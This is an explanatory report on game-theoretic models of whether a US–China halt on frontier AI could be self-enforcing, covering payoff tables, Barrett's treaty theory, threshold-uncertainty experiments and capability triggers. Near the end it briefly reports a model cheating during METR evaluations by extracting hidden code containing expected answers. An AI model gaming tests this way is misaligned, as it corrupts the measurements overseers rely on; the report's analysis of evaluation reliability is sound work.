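# Self-Enforcing International Agreements and Frontier AI Halts

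## What a self-enforcing halt is and what has to be checked

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every party prefers to join and keep, even though no outside authority can force it to. Economists developed the idea for bargains that no court would uphold, then applied it to treaties between states. It also applies to proposals for a halt in frontier artificial intelligence, an agreed stop to training or research that would push AI capability past a stated level. Such a halt would have to hold between rivals, chiefly the United States and China, and would last only while each found halting better than racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, is a draft that sets out what members would restrict and how they would press outsiders to follow, but whether members would comply is a separate question.

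### Why nobody can enforce a halt

States are sovereign, with no higher body to govern them. In his 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett points out that this makes taking part in a treaty voluntary in two ways. A state need not negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty. Once it has ratified one, it has a legal duty to comply, but often nobody can force it to. The International Court of Justice can only put pressure on a government.

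Most treaties also let members withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that several of them let a party withdraw if it cites "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many members, including the United States, do not accept that withdrawal as valid, but their objection has not brought North Korea back. The AI agreement that Finke recommends would also let a member leave, on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

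A conditional halt takes effect only when AI systems reach a capability trigger, a level of capability that the parties name in advance, so somebody also has to decide when that has happened. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. It also reports that the tests needed for this decision are immature, because rewording a prompt can change a model's results considerably and nobody knows how to make the tests both reliable and comprehensive. A year later, Finke still listed among the open problems a definition of capability levels that developers could not get round. A government with a reason to continue training can therefore deny, in good faith or bad, that its systems have reached the trigger. It can also decide for itself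 whether its rivals are complying.

Reputation eases this problem somewhat. Barrett notes that a state known for breaking its word finds later agreements harder to get, and Finke considers this the main reason great powers would respect a limit on AI. Other authors want a stronger safeguard, hardware that would let members jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and shut it down if a member cheats. Such hardware would solve much of the enforcement problem if states built and trusted it, but Finke takes the pessimistic case and assumes that they have not.

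### Participation and compliance

Participation is whether a state joins the agreement, and compliance is whether a member does what it promised. A treaty can have high participation and poor compliance, or the reverse.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories, by Finke's count, and none of them possesses nuclear weapons. Its members find compliance easy because they have no such weapons to give up, but the treaty does not bind the states whose arsenals it is supposed to abolish. An AI halt would have the same problem if every country without a frontier laboratory signed it and no country with one did.

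The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, so participation is close to universal, but compliance has been a problem. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, yet ran a weapons programme while it was a party, through three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, puts the programme at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation as president of Russia.

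Barrett argues that the two tests are linked. A member that gives notice and leaves has no further obligations, so a treaty that cannot keep its members in cannot make them comply either. He also argues that the worst a violator can credibly do is behave as though it had never joined, so a punishment harsh enough to keep states in the treaty is also enough to make them comply. This is persuasive for pollution, but it leaves out concealment, which matters for an AI halt. A state that leaves openly alerts its rivals, who can resume training at once, while a state that stays in and trains in secret has no competition until someone finds out. Cheating can therefore benefit a state more than leaving, so an assessor has to test compliance separately.

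### The payoff table

The smallest model of the problem has two states, each of which either halts or races. A state's payoff is T if it alone races, C if both halt, R if both race, and S if it alone halts. The running example uses T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B halts | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
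| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured them. More elaborate versions also use unmeasured numbers. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower, and gets 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 for the same four payoffs. He builds them from the values he puts on a country's survival and on strategic control, and concedes that no evidence guides those values.

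An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. If both states halt, A can move from 3 to 5 by switching to racing, so mutual halting is not an equilibrium. If both race, A would drop from 1 to 0 by stopping alone. The same is true for B. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium in the table, even though both states prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. If the states play it only once, no promise to halt is self-enforcing.

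Suppose that racing alone carries such a high risk of losing control of the resulting system that T falls from 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A state whose rival halts now prefers to halt as well (3 against 2), while a state whose rival races still prefers to race (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both states halt and one where both race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on a moratorium on superintelligence, call this the world of "Trust", because the states keep racing in it for fear of being the only one to stop. A halt here needs reassurance more than punishment. Researchers disagree about which game the great powers are in. Gan assumes the prisoner's dilemma, whereas for Roussel and colleagues the answer depends above all on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be.

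States in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep a halt if they meet again. In the example with T = 5, a state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2 in that period. If the other side responds by racing from then on, the cheating state gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss of 2 each time. Whether the losses outweigh the gain depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, the loss of 2 next period counts as 1.8 today and the loss in the period after that as 1.62, and these two alone outweigh the gain. With δ = 0.2, the losses count as 0.4, then 0.08, and so on, and never total more than 0.5 however long the race lasts, so the state cheats.

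Joining looks simpler in the table. When only two states matter, either can prevent the halt by refusing, so each compares 3 with 1 and joins. With a third capable state, that comparison no longer holds, because two states might halt without the third. The state that stays out, called the hold-out, would then get something closer to 5.

### Where the theory came from

The idea that enemies might hold each other to restraint comes from the nuclear arms race. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a young scholar of nuclear strategy, published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), traces the book to discussions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the summer before. The book starts from "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military affairs. The political scientist Robert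 Jervis explains why this was bold in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Even hardened cold warriors, he writes, would grant that the United States and the Soviet Union shared some interests. Schelling and Halperin found a shared interest in military policy itself, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. Both sides could lose a war, so each had a reason to hold back if the other did. In the table's terms, both ranked C above R.

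Lester Telser, an economist at the University of Chicago, stated the general rule for self-enforcement in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). A party ends an agreement exactly when its immediate gain from doing so exceeds everything it expects to gain by continuing, discounted to the present. This is the calculation with δ. Telser's 1987 chapter of the same title adds the conditions that make the rule suitable for treaties: the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred, and the injured side's only remedy is to end the agreement.

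In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) applied the idea to environmental treaties, which also have no third party to enforce them, and found that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

### What carries over from pollution to AI

A frontier AI halt also has no enforcer, and the danger is again shared. Roussel and colleagues treat a loss of control over superintelligence as a public harm that falls on both the developer and its rival, so a state that races puts part of the risk on everyone else, much as a polluter does.

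AI involves fewer players, which seems to make it the easier case. Barrett calls it "a gross error" to assume that only two countries play all such games in a world of about 190. Assuming two players is more defensible for AI. Roussel and colleagues justify it by citing the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and Gan observes that cooperation is easier when there are few players and their shared stake is large. That advantage could shrink, and Finke's scenario already includes states outside the agreement with a smaller but real capacity to develop frontier AI.

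Rivalry makes a self-enforcing agreement harder to sustain for AI than for pollution. A country that keeps polluting mostly wants to save money, whereas a state might well race in AI to dominate its neighbours. Roussel and colleagues represent the prize as a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 (the winner gains no edge over the loser) to 1 (the winner takes everything). They find that a smaller advantage leaves more room for a stable moratorium. If the advantage is decisive, the threat of retaliation no longer deters, because a state that has already won need not fear a race next year. In Gan's model, a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance that the others do not answer in time, ends the game, so there is no later round in which to punish it. Whether AI would produce such a winner is far from settled, and Roussel and colleagues cite work that challenges the assumption.

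The speed of AI progress also matters. Finke notes that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so the countries that signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer could agree on research first and leave binding limits for later. He thinks an AI agreement would need restrictions from the start, because AI capability grows fast and exponentially. He also puts American models only about seven months ahead of China's, which are the next closest. With a gap that small, a violation that went unnoticed for a year or so could change which country leads.

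### The questions, in order

Barrett's complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, was that its negotiators lavished attention on emission limits and gave little thought to participation and enforcement. He would have had them ask first what kind of agreement they could enforce. Kyoto did better on compliance than he feared: Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found every party with a target in compliance for 2008–2012, nine of them only after using the treaty's flexibility mechanisms. But they count just 36 countries that fully participated. His advice still seems right for an AI halt, and it suggests putting the questions in this order:

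1. What does each state get from T, C, R and S, and which game do those payoffs make? If a state that matters ranks a mutual race above a mutual halt, it has no reason to join on the terms offered.
2. How sure are the states about where the danger begins, and does a halt still appeal to them if they are unsure?
3. Does the threat of a resumed race cost a cheat more than cheating gains it, given how much that state cares about the future?
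4. Would the other states find out in time, on evidence they trust, and would they then really carry out the threat?
5. Which states would join, and would any member gain by leaving or any hold-out by staying outside?
6. How strict can the halt be before some state prefers to cheat or to leave?
7. How long do these answers hold while chips and algorithms improve, and if one of them fails, which terms could the parties change to repair it?

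## Setting down the payoffs and finding which game states are in

To judge a real proposal, an assessor has to replace the running example's invented numbers with realistic values of T, C, R and S. These depend on how much better it is to get the technology first than second, how bad a catastrophe would be for everyone, how much racing improves a state's chance of coming first, and what the states give up by waiting. Depending on the values, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, or one in which neither state wants a halt.

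Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which rival teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. They found that competition leads the teams to skimp on safety, and that a disaster becomes more likely when the teams know too much about each other's progress. But as Roussel and colleagues describe it, a disaster in the model is never worse for a team than total defeat. A team that expects to lose therefore has nothing more to lose by taking risks, so the assumption itself removes much of the case for a halt.

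### RAND's one-round game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, offer the simplest way to fill in the table. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

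- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

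(A and B are payoffs here, and have nothing to do with State A and State B in the earlier table.)

If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is its gain from breaking ranks, so accelerating against a restrained rival pays exactly when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the payoff gap between first and second place, multiplied by how much accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first. If its rival is already accelerating, a country always does better to accelerate too, because it bears c either way and holding back only lowers its chance of coming first. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the inequality holds, and a coordination game when c is larger.

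If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes at c = 2. The four payoffs are then T = 8 − c, C = 6, R = 6 − c and S = 4 − c.

| Shared cost | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Coordination game |

Surprisingly little danger can take the countries out of the prisoner's dilemma. First place is worth 8 more than second, but a shared loss, c, of just over 2 is enough because acceleration raises a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 75 per cent. Even if acceleration made victory almost certain, the threshold would be c = 4. If c is an expected loss, a 2 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 100 brings it to 2. But c counts only the danger that acceleration adds, so a government that thinks careful development is nearly as dangerous as hasty development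 would set c low, even if it were terrified of AGI.

### Adding the cost of waiting

In RAND's game, somebody always develops AGI, so two restrained countries still expect 6 each. Under a halt, both go without the benefits of AI beyond the capability trigger for as long as the halt lasts. Abraham and colleagues' one-round game has no term for this loss. Suppose that a mutual halt lowers each country's payoff by d because it delays benefits such as new medicines and economic growth. C then falls to 6 − d. The other three payoffs stay the same because in each of those cases at least one country continues development.

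In the table's coordination game, c = 3. With d = 0.5, C is 5.5 and still beats T, which is 5. With d = 2, C is 4, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. With d = 4, C is 2, which is less than the 3 they get from racing each other. Game theorists call this last case a deadlock. No threat or inspection could sustain a halt there, because both countries would rather race. These figures are again illustrative, but a proposal that leaves out the losses from delay will make its halt look more stable than it is.

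### Four worlds at different levels of fear

The preprint by Roussel and colleagues concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. It adds two things to RAND's picture: one state can be ahead of the other, and nobody is certain what it takes to build the technology. Each state either pauses, which means developing with maximum safety, or races. The model has these parts:

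- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, sets the prize. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how far the leader's advantage translates into victory. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).
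- The cost of losing control, K, falls on both states. Since a safe win is worth 1, K = 4 means that losing control is four times as bad as winning is good.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The remaining 15 per cent is thus the risk of disaster when a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such surveys are a weak basis. In return for this risk, the racing state gains speed, which multiplies its odds of beating a pausing rival by e^((1 − s)/σ).

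For two equal rivals (Δ = 0) with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so C = 0.5. The other payoffs are T = 0.695 − 0.1226K, R = 0.425 − 0.15K and S = 0.1824 − 0.1226K. T drops below C when K passes 1.59, and S rises above R when K passes 8.86.

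| Cost of losing control | T | C | R | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| K = 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Do what the rival does |
| K = 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. RAND's game has no counterpart to Safe Harmony, because both countries suffer the full harm even if only one accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Its pause therefore cuts the overall risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12. When K is large enough, that small reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that the state gives up by pausing.

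The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. With Δ = 0.2 and everything else as before, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both pause. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. Applying the same formulas shows that both states race when K is below about 1.4, both pause when it is above about 3.6, and in between the leader pauses while the laggard races. A lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, so a mutual pause needs more than twice the K = 1.6 it needed at parity. Finke estimates that America leads by seven months, but this does not convert into a particular value of Δ, so nobody can say whether the United States and China are above or below the threshold for a mutual pause.

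The thresholds also move with the other assumptions. At parity, cutting W to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed matters less when nobody knows how far away the finish is. (Uncertainty about where the danger begins needs a separate test.) If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. The rise is smaller than one might expect because the model uses the same number for speed and danger, so a safer race is automatically a slower one. In reality, a laboratory might find a way to go fast at little extra risk, which would make racing more attractive than these figures suggest.

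### What a "pause" means in the model

The 0.5 comes from the model's assumption that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. This is a slow and careful contest, though the paper calls it a moratorium, which normally means something stricter. The states choose only once, as in RAND's one-round game, so neither can punish the other later.

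*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, is a better guide to a halt in the stricter sense. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds, so C = 0. A state that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its system. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing control is worth −K, and the chance of losing control is q. The expected payoff from building alone is then (1 − q) − qK, which falls below zero once q exceeds 1/(1 + K). The switch to a coordination game therefore comes at a 10 per cent chance of losing control if that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

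With Roussel and colleagues' 15 per cent in this formula, K has to exceed about 5.7 before a halt is an equilibrium, compared with their own threshold of 1.6 at parity. Governments therefore have to be far more afraid to keep to a halt that denies everyone the technology than to keep to an agreement to build it carefully. Studies of careful development are weak evidence that states would accept a halt.

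The post also shows that the damage from losing the race to a rival does not enter the formula, because the switch depends only on T and C, and the state does not lose to a rival in either case. Fear of losing lowers S, so a state needs more reassurance before it stops, but it does not turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

### The dispute over which game is real

Much of the public case for racing is about the danger of stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in October 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its example, according to Roussel and colleagues, was the head of Alibaba announcing a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If that is right, S is worse than R, but this is also true in a coordination game, so the argument is a reason to avoid a unilateral stop, not a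 mutual one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument that would establish a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2024 passage quoted in the forum post, he called any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence "extremely unstable". He thought breakout was too easy and could give a state a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage, which amounts to a claim that T exceeds C. He added that climate treaties have gone badly, although climate looks like a much easier problem. Aschenbrenner also regards a lead as good for safety, since the United States could spend part of it on making its systems safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

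Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of this argument but draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care above all about survival. Then a rival that sees the project coming has reason to attack it before it is finished. If the rival can steal the research, it has less need to attack, but the lead disappears. Losing control of the system also becomes more dangerous, because by assumption it could defeat the great powers' armed forces, and more likely, because a decisive lead probably requires progress too fast for methods of control to keep up. Even if none of this happens, the few people who command the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that T is lower than C and that the states face a "trust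 dilemma", their name for the coordination game.

The part about control seems the strongest, while the threat of war is more doubtful. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think the risk of war would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

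Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. This depends heavily on the payoffs. In a coordination game, a state should halt when its confidence that the other will halt is at least

(R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

Their illustrative table, read in the way that fits their text, has T = 2, C = 10, R = 1 and S = 0. The formula then gives 1/9, so a state could halt even if it thought its rival was quite likely to be cheating. But elsewhere they describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if America does not. They treat Chinese dominance as equally bad as losing control, so the United States builds. On those assumptions, it would stop only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. Both examples describe the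 same type of game, but the second is nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

Other critics of racing dispute the size of the prize. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, partly because espionage could soon erase it. If they are right, A − B in RAND's game and W in the later model are both smaller, and so is the temptation to cheat. Writing later with Rendall and colleagues, they ask how Aschenbrenner's plan was supposed to work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime once it was ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants one.

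Neither side has shown which game the great powers are in, because that depends on the probability of losing control of AI, which nobody knows. If the chance is 15 per cent, a state that values its own survival has good reason to prefer a mutual halt to building alone. If it is 1 per cent, the forum post's formula favours a halt only if doom is at least 99 times as bad as winning is good, and a government might well take the gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

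### Whose perceptions decide

Governments act on the payoffs they believe in. If losing control would be ten times as bad as winning is good, but a president thinks the idea is science fiction, he will choose as though K were close to zero. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk by 28 countries the same year, and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of researchers' views and official statements, but they reveal little about what leaders would give up. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by some of the same researchers for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risks.

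The two governments may also believe different things. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", whereas China, according to Rendall and colleagues, does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. According to the forum post, Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though its author admits to being a layperson on China. Alibaba's plans suggest more interest in racing, but they are not government policy.

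Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs for later work. Unequal beliefs matter because one government that sees little risk is enough to prevent a mutual halt, however worried the other is. For example, suppose RAND's values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 apply again, but one government puts the shared cost at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The government with the lower estimate sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. The other would have kept to a mutual halt but does not want to stop alone, so it races too.

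If the worried government is frightened enough, it may pause alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model at parity, a state that believes K = 10 will pause even when it knows that its rival believes K = 1 and will race. The reckless rival then wins about four times in five.

A halt can fail even when both governments are worried. Suppose each puts c at 3 but thinks the other puts it at 1. Each would keep the agreement if the other did, but expects the other to race, so both race. Rendall and colleagues fear something close to this, with American talk of a race pushing China into one it had not planned to run. For a halt to hold, each government therefore also has to know that the other is worried. An assessor should fill in the table once for each government, using that government's own beliefs, and then find out what each thinks the other's table contains.

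## Allowing for uncertainty about where the danger begins

The payoff tables treat racing as one choice with one level of risk. In practice, states would approach dangerous AI one training run at a time, and they might pass a point beyond which they lose control. Whether they stop before that point depends a good deal on whether they know where it is.

### The step that crosses the line

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each further step in capability gains the state that takes it 5, and that every state loses 100 if any state crosses the line. If everyone knows that the next step crosses the line, a state that takes it gains 5 and loses 100, so it stops even without inspectors or threats of retaliation. But a state that expects its rival to cross anyway will lose the 100 whatever it does, so it may as well take the 5. This is a coordination game, so a treaty only has to reassure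 each state that the others will stop.

Now suppose the line is equally likely to be at any of the next 50 steps. Each step adds a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of 2. The gain is still 5, so the state continues. The same calculation applies to every later step, until the states have taken all 50 and have certainly crossed the line.

Each step also adds 2 to every other state's expected loss. If ten states share the danger, a step that gains one of them 5 raises the group's total expected loss by 20. Each state still does better by continuing, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

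If the states can narrow the line's location to a range of fewer than 100/5 = 20 steps, each step adds an expected loss of more than 5 and restraint is self-enforcing. When only two states share the danger, a step in the 50-step case adds a combined expected loss of 4, which is less than the 5 gained by the state that takes it. The two states then have no reason to stop, even jointly, unless that gain comes at the rival's expense. On these numbers, two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when the range is between 20 and 40 steps, and in a deadlock when it is wider.

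Uncertainty about the damage, by contrast, need not make the last step worth taking. If the states know where the line is but think the loss could be anything from 50 to 150, the expected loss is still 100, which outweighs the gain from that step.

These calculations assume that states choose their total number of steps in advance. If states could instead detect immediately that they had crossed the line, each safe step would leave fewer places where the line could be. After 31 safe steps, only 19 places remain, so the next step carries an expected loss of about 5.3 and the state stops. But the chance of getting that far safely is only 38 per cent, and if states discovered a loss of control only later, they would learn much less from apparently safe steps.

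### Barrett's theory of approaching catastrophes

Barrett (2013) worked out this idea for greenhouse gases in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. In his model, N identical countries each choose once how much to cut their emissions. Each unit that any country cuts is worth b to every country, because it slows gradual warming. Cutting q units costs a country cq²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also loses X.

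In Barrett's example, there are 20 countries, b = c = 1, and the threshold is known to be 600. To avoid the catastrophe, each country has to cut 30 units, at a cost of 450. A country that considered only its own benefit from slower warming would cut 1 unit, at a cost of 0.5. Dropping from 30 units to 1 would save it 449.5 and lose it 29 in extra warming, a net gain of 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. If X, each country's loss from the catastrophe, is larger than 420.5, no country wants to cut less, because doing so would bring the catastrophe on. A treaty with all 20 countries as members can then hold, because "nature herself enforces an agreement". Avoiding the catastrophe is worth it to the group once X reaches 50, but between 50 and 420.5 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where he finds that treaties usually achieve little.

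If the threshold could be anywhere from 500 to 700, the countries have to cut 700 units to be safe, or 35 each. The last unit costs a country about 35, gains it 1 from slower warming and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1/200. Cutting that unit is worthwhile for the country only if X/200 is at least 34, which means X must be at least 6,800. For the group, safety is worth the cost once X reaches about 113. Uncertainty therefore makes the countries want to cut more as a group, but gives each country less reason to cut its share.

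With a narrow range of 590 to 610, the same calculation gives an X of 590, not far above the 420.5 for a known threshold. Barrett's table gives 8,703 for the narrow range and 11,560 for the wide one. These much higher figures look like mistakes, since his formula for a country's best choice gives the lower numbers. His conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, but a little uncertainty does less harm than his table implies.

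If countries care only about average outcomes, uncertainty about X, the size of the loss, does not change their behavior in the model. They respond to the expected loss as they would to a known loss of the same size.

### The laboratory tests

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each student had €11 to play with, plus €20 to cover any losses, and could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but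 neither was binding.

When the threshold was 150 chips, each student's fair share was 15. A student who held back the five expensive chips in that share saved €5 but, if everyone else contributed exactly 15, lost more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra €1 chip within that range returned 5 cents to the student who contributed it and cut the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, worth another 15 cents. The student got back 20 cents in total, while the group as a whole got €2.

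Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested where cooperation breaks down. They kept two versions of the earlier game and tried three narrower ranges with 300 new students. Each expensive chip has a net cost of 95 cents, so in theory cooperation should break down at a range of about 15.8 chips (15/0.95). The table combines the two studies.

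| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 154 |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 117 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 113 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With ten groups per version, the difference between eight successes and four could easily be luck, but the collapse beyond the dividing line is too large to be luck. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm.

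Narrowing the threshold's range from 100–200 to 140–160 raised the average pool from 77 chips to 117, but no group reached even 140. Measuring a threshold more precisely may therefore do little for an agreement until the uncertainty falls below the dividing line.

Promises also became less reliable. With a known threshold and a €15 loss, 98 per cent of the students contributed at least what they had pledged, but only 18 per cent did so when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. On average, the students facing that uncertainty proposed a higher group target than those who knew the threshold, but contributed about half as much. When governments do not know where the danger begins, an ambitious declaration is weak evidence of what they will do.

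### What a sharp capability trigger would do

The danger may not begin exactly at the capability trigger that the parties choose. The trigger can still work like a known threshold if every state expects the others to resume racing once somebody crosses it, because the rivals' response then serves as the penalty. Suppose the violator gains 5 from each step past the trigger and loses 40 when the others respond. If the trigger is sharp, the state stops. If the others could respond at any of the next 20 steps, each step adds an expected loss of only 2, and the state edges forward. A milder penalty therefore requires a sharper trigger. A penalty of 40 can deter only if the range is less than 40/5 = 8 steps, compared with 20 steps for the catastrophe, which carries a loss of 100.

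Current measurements are a poor basis for an exact trigger. One candidate is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a treaty had set its trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have used that test to show whether a model had reached it.

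METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also call the capabilities "harder to measure" in the title of their report on the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are stronger at coding than at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A trigger based on coding could therefore take effect well before one based on research judgment.

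A test can give an ambiguous result even within its normal range. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

### When the judges disagree

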